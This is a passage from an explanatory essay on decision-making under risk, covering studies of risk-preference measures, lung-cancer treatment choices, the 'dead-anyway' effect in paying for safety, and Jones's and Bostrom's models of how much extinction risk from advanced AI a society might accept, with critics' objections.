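If the hypothesis is right, the students all had the same beliefs about the chances, but the Chinese students had less to lose. The difference that Weber and Hsee call risk perception would then be a difference in utility, like the one between Ana and Ben. The students were told the chances, so a lower rating of riskiness can hardly mean a lower estimate of the probability of loss.

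### Whether some people are just bolder

People can be bold in one area and cautious in another, but some seem to take risks in everything. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) looked for such a general tendency in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. In their study, 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin each spent a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two were scores from questionnaires, with questions such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" Nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them paid, such as choosing between lotteries. The other eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

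If these measures all measured the same thing, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025), two measures of the same thing should have a correlation of at least 0.5, but the average correlations were far lower.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires with each other | 0.20 |
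| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 |
| Questionnaires with reports of risky behaviour | 0.13 |
| Questionnaires with behavioural tasks | 0.06 |
| Behavioural tasks with reports of risky behaviour | 0.03 |

Frey and colleagues found a general factor, a single score that captures what many of their measures of risk-taking have in common, as the general factor of intelligence does for mental tests. Their model explained 31% of the variation in all the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. It came almost entirely from the questionnaires and the reports of behaviour. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones. The average correlation was 0.68 for questionnaires and 0.46 for behavioural tasks.

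Later research has supported the main results. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. Self-reports were again more stable than behavioural tasks, although this varied with age and the area of life. Agreement between measures was low.

The tasks may do badly partly because their results are noisy, but the gap remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for this. The prizes may also have been too small for people to take seriously. Pedroni (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared several choice-based measures of risk preference and found that people did not use the same strategy in each. This suggests that people may work out a preference when asked for one, and that different methods lead them to different answers. This is a problem for economists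 who trust what people choose more than what they say, including those who infer utilities from gambles. Some are trying to improve the tasks. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, add measures such as temperance, the preference for facing two independent risks in different situations rather than both in the same one.

A general factor is compatible with differences between areas of life. Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020), in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, gave 3,123 American adults a later version of the questionnaire that Weber, Blais and Betz had developed. A model with a general factor and six specific ones, for areas such as gambling and health, explained 44% of the variation. Of that explained variation, the general factor accounted for 38% and the specific factors for 62%. People therefore seem to have a general tendency towards risk, but knowing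 how boldly someone invests tells us only a little about whether they will ride a bicycle without a helmet.

### What the questionnaires measure

A score that stays the same for six months does not necessarily measure an attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questions about risk by recalling what they have done in ordinary life, which would explain why their answers are so consistent. But what people have done depends on what they believed, what they wanted and what they had to lose. Ben would give cautious answers about dangerous sports for as long as he needed his hands for the violin. His stable score would help predict whether he will take up rock climbing, but it would not show that he dislikes risk.

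In some questionnaires, respondents state a limit instead. In one that Nathan Kogan and Michael Wallach published in 1964, a 45-year-old accountant has a heart condition that will force him to work less, change his diet and give up his favourite pastimes. An operation would cure him completely but might kill him. Respondents choose the lowest chance of success at which he should have it. By the threshold formula, someone who answers "5 in 10" values life with the condition halfway between a cure and death, and someone who answers "9 in 10" values it much closer to a cure. The two may feel the same about risk and disagree only about how bad life with the condition would be.

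Kogan and Wallach added up the answers to 12 such dilemmas, from different areas of life, to give each person a single score. Weber and colleagues found that this score did not correlate significantly with willingness to take risks in any of their five areas. Their own questionnaire did better, with scores for health, recreation and ethics that correlated at 0.64 to 0.74 with how often students said they had recently taken such risks. For money the figure was only 0.37, and for choices in a card game with real prizes it was 0.28.

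The weak result for money is a problem because financial companies often use questionnaires to assess a client's attitude to risk, as the law requires, before selling them an investment. A client who scores as cautious may expect share prices to fall, need the money for a house next year or hate uncertainty. Better information about shares might change the mind of a client who expects prices to fall, but one who needs the money next year would be right to stay out of the market whatever the adviser said about average returns.

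## Accepting a chance of death or catastrophe

When the bad outcome is death, the threshold formula still applies, but the person has to decide how much different lengths of life are worth to them. Five-year survival rates, which are often used to compare cancer treatments, don't take those values into account.

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Compared with radiation, surgery may improve patients' chances of surviving five years and may lengthen their lives on average, but some patients die from the operation. The researchers measured how each patient valued years of life by asking about gambles with even chances of a longer life or immediate death. The patients were very reluctant to risk dying at once. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival figures, they found that radiation was the better treatment for several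 patients.

Some invented figures show how this can happen.

| Result | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 10% | 0% |
| Two more years | 55% | 80% |
| Twelve more years | 35% | 20% |

Surgery gives patients an average of 5.3 years of life, against 4.0 for radiation, and better five-year survival. If we value immediate death at 0, twelve years at 1 and two years at x, surgery is worth 0.55x + 0.35 and radiation 0.8x + 0.2, so radiation is better when x is above 0.6. Someone who values every year equally has an x of 1/6 and should choose surgery. But a patient who mainly wants to settle their affairs and see a daughter married this summer may think two years are worth most of what twelve would be.

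A patient could also have a high x out of dislike for gambling with death, as Clara dislikes gambling with her fingertips. The interviews could not show which reason a patient had. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, add that a gamble with an even chance of immediate death may repel people for reasons unrelated to years of life. A patient with a rule against suicide may refuse to consider the gamble, and will then look more risk averse than another method would suggest. Another patient may think a quick death under anaesthetic more dignified than a slow one, but cannot express this in answer to a question about time. McNeil and her colleagues later replaced immediate death with death in a few months.

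The wording of a choice also affects how much risk people accept. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports a study in which people imagined that they had lung cancer. They were 238 patients with other chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. More of them chose surgery when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying. A 90% chance of surviving an operation is the same as a 10% chance of dying in it, so differences in beliefs about the risk or in values do not explain the result.

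Not everyone is reluctant to risk early death, either. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, more than half of the patients always chose the option with the best chance of being alive after five years. The study could not measure the highest risk of side effects these patients would accept, because none of the risks offered was high enough to change their choice. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy firefighters and executives about cancer of the larynx, where radiation saves fewer lives than surgery but usually preserves the voice. About a fifth would have chosen radiation.

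British guidelines recommended that deaths from surgery should not exceed 8% for removing a whole lung and 4% for removing one lobe, whoever the patient was. According to Dowie and Wildman's *Choosing the surgical mortality threshold for high risk patients*, these limits came from a notion of what surgical mortality ought to be. Under the threshold formula, each patient's limit instead depends on how long they would live without surgery and how much they value those years.

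### What people will pay for a lower chance of dying

Economists often measure how much people value safety by what they will pay for it, but that amount depends on how likely they already are to die.

Suppose someone has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun and can pay to have one bullet removed. Many people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational person should do the opposite. Removing the only bullet raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, and removing one of four raises it from 2/6 to 3/6, so the gain is one sixth in both cases. But the player is more likely to die when there are four bullets, and money is usually worth less to people if they die than if they live, so giving it up is a smaller loss.

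Suppose the player has $36,000, and their utility is √w if they live with w dollars and 0 if they die, however much money they have left. They would pay at most $11,000 to remove the only bullet, because √(36,000 − 11,000) = 5/6 · √36,000. They would pay at most $20,000 to remove one of four bullets, because 3/6 · √(36,000 − 20,000) = 2/6 · √36,000.

More generally, if p is the chance of dying, the payment for a small reduction r is approximately

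r · [U(alive) − U(dead)] / [p·U′(dead) + (1 − p)·U′(alive)]

where U′ is the utility of one more dollar in each state. The top line is what the person gains from the reduction, and the bottom line is what a dollar is worth to them on average. As p rises, more of the weight falls on the state in which a dollar is worth little, so the person will pay more dollars for the same gain. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect. In their example, a person with 50 units of wealth pays 15.7 to reduce a 25% chance of death by 6.25 percentage points. With the same utility function and a 75% chance of death, the same reduction would be worth 25.5.

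A second effect works the other way, because the more people pay, the more each remaining dollar matters to them. A community near a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to remove a risk expected to cause 0.1 deaths. One person bearing all of that risk, a 10% chance of death, would be unlikely to pay that much. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the risk reduction and the starting risk.

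The dead-anyway effect also depends on what people can do with their money before they die. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) notes that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no annuities or life insurance. Someone who could exchange what they would leave behind for a larger income while alive would leave less money unused at death.

Two people who value life, death and money identically may pay different amounts for the same safety measure if one faces a higher risk of death. Anyone who concluded that the person paying more valued life more would be mistaken, and might misdirect public money. Pratt and Zeckhauser think governments should correct for this "dead-anyway effect", because a person at high risk of death spends money that is worth little to them, while the government spends everyone's money.

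### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Some writers have applied the same reasoning to risks that a whole society might take. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should go on using an artificial intelligence (AI) that would make people much richer but might wipe them out.

Suppose that while the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so that after T years it has risen from c₀ to c = c₀·e^(gT). Each year also carries a chance δ of human extinction, so the probability that humanity survives all T years is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and risk happen at once, after which the survivors consume c for ever. With the utility of death at 0, expected utility is proportional to

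e^(−δT) · u(c₀·e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future only multiply this expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T. Differentiating with respect to T gives

e^(−δT) · [g·c·u′(c) − δ·u(c)].

The first term in the brackets is what another year of growth adds to utility, and the second is the utility that another year of risk is expected to destroy. Society should continue while the first is larger and stop when they are equal:

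u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about safety imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 to them, and they consume about $40,000 each per year, so Jones sets the left side at 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the society should stop when this value reaches 10.

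How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which Jones describes with a parameter γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. If today's consumption is counted as 1, a γ of 1 gives the logarithmic function u = 6 + ln(c). The left side of the condition is then also 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4 and consumption is about 55 times today's. If γ is 2, then u = 7 − 1/c and the left side is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 times today's.

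| γ | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The yearly chance of extinction is 1% in every row, and all three societies value a year of life today at six years of consumption. The cautious societies are cautious because they gain less from becoming rich, not because they dread extinction more. If γ is 2, today's utility is 6 and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7.

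Beliefs matter as much as utility here. If δ is 2%, the right side of the condition is 5, which is below today's 6, and none of the three societies should use the AI at all. A logarithmic society would go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none because it raised its estimate of δ from 1% to 2% a year. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, and experts could easily disagree by more than one percentage point.

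In a second model, society decides once whether to use the AI, and if it does, it faces the whole risk immediately. If it doesn't, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
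| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% follows from the threshold formula. If utility would otherwise stay at today's level of 6, the threshold for a utility of 7 would be 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain without the AI, and with Jones's figures this halves the threshold.

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1. Checking γ against this intuition is sensible, much like Ben comparing his refusal with his estimate of how bad numbness would be. But it means Jones chose the utility function partly by an intuition about acceptable risk, then used that function to calculate acceptable risk.

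The last column is much higher than the first because longer life, unlike extra wealth, does not quickly lose its value in this model. Jones says that deaths avoided and deaths risked are in the same units. If we barely discount the distant future and the AI offers infinite consumption but no extra life, the cutoff falls to about 3% for a γ of 2, because there is more to lose. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%, because future people would enjoy the longer lives too.

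### Bostrom's comparison of lifespans

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life rather than consumption. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary ageing and disease.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises expected remaining life when

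(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the threshold formula with years of life as the utilities and death at 0. If success brought only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The calculation assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once. He therefore also uses a utility function that rises with the number of years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. In other versions, he discounts future years by 3% a year and counts years after a successful launch as twice as good. These assumptions give the following thresholds for the simple choice.

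| How people value remaining life | Highest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Years to the power 0.74 | 93% |
| 3% discount, later years twice as good | 72% |
| 3% discount, later years twice as good, total to the power 0.74 | 61% |

The concave function makes little difference, partly because it is only slightly curved. Someone with this function would refuse the coin toss, but would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to go from 40 years to 80. McNeil's patients were probably much more cautious. A person who would accept at most 10% for the same doubling has a function with a power of about 0.15, and their threshold for 1,400 years is 42%. For someone who would accept at most 1%, that threshold is 5%. The studies behind the 0.74 figure covered ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people would value centuries.

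Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch, because waiting allows more safety research but people die in the meantime. Suppose that the risk is 50% today, that research cuts it by 5% of its current level each year, and that every year of life counts equally. Under Bostrom's formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk has fallen to 32%. Waiting another year would raise the chance of success from about 68% to 70%, a relative gain of a little over 2%, but about the same share of people would die during that year. Bostrom finds that concave utility lengthens the wait and lowers the risk at launch, but not dramatically.

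The recommended launch time varies from person to person. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Jones likewise expects people with low consumption to accept more risk for a higher standard of living. In both cases, a worse fallback explains the greater willingness to take risks, as it would if Ben's wrist hurt more.

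Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to a critic, he added that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below that level. This describes the arithmetic fairly, although the paper titles a table of these figures "Acceptable AI-risk".

### What the critics would still dispute if they agreed on the odds

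Some of Bostrom's opponents may share his values. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, regard superintelligence as an almost certain disaster. At a 99% chance of extinction, people would live an expected 14 more years if it were launched and 40 if it were not, so refusing would also be the better choice under Bostrom's simple model.

Critics have also objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. This too is a disagreement about facts, and it affects how long people could expect to live without the technology. If ordinary research were likely to give people 200 years, the threshold would fall from 97% to 86%. Bostrom considers this possibility and finds that better medicine would justify a longer wait. Putting Bostrom's death rate into Jones's second model, with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, raises the cutoff to about 50%. Much of the gap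 between the two authors' figures therefore comes from their different assumptions about what a successful AI would do.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, although much of his earlier work is about future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out people he cares about. Bostrom has said that he does not hold the view all things considered, but thinks its implications are worth working out. The view has a large effect on the results. In the example of the 50% risk, if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

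A related objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Each person's chances are the same as when there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, so the simple model treats the two cases alike. Yet most people would be horrified at killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries. The critic adds that a gamble with everyone's life is even worse, because if it fails, nobody is left to have descendants.

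Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had equal chances. The second point explains why someone might prefer the gamble, but it doesn't help those who think both options are monstrous. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and says that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. They see extinction as a greater loss than the sum of the individual deaths, and a utility function over one person's years or consumption cannot include the difference.

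Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want for themselves. He expects that most people, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject 95%, 20% and even 1%. He has no survey to support this. But if he is right, and people would also refuse a 1% risk for 1,400 years, those who cared only about the number of years would have to think that 1,360 extra years added barely 1% to the value of the 40 they have left, which seems unlikely. They may care about their grandchildren or about humanity continuing, or not want to live in such a world. They may also doubt that they would get the 1,400 years, in which case their refusal is little evidence of what they value.

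Häggström's last objection is about consent, not probabilities or the value of outcomes. He argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A surgeon who knew Ana's utilities exactly could calculate that the operation was best for her, but would still need her consent. Ben, with a lower threshold, could refuse the operation. If a government or company launched a superintelligence, both of them would face the same risk, whatever their thresholds.
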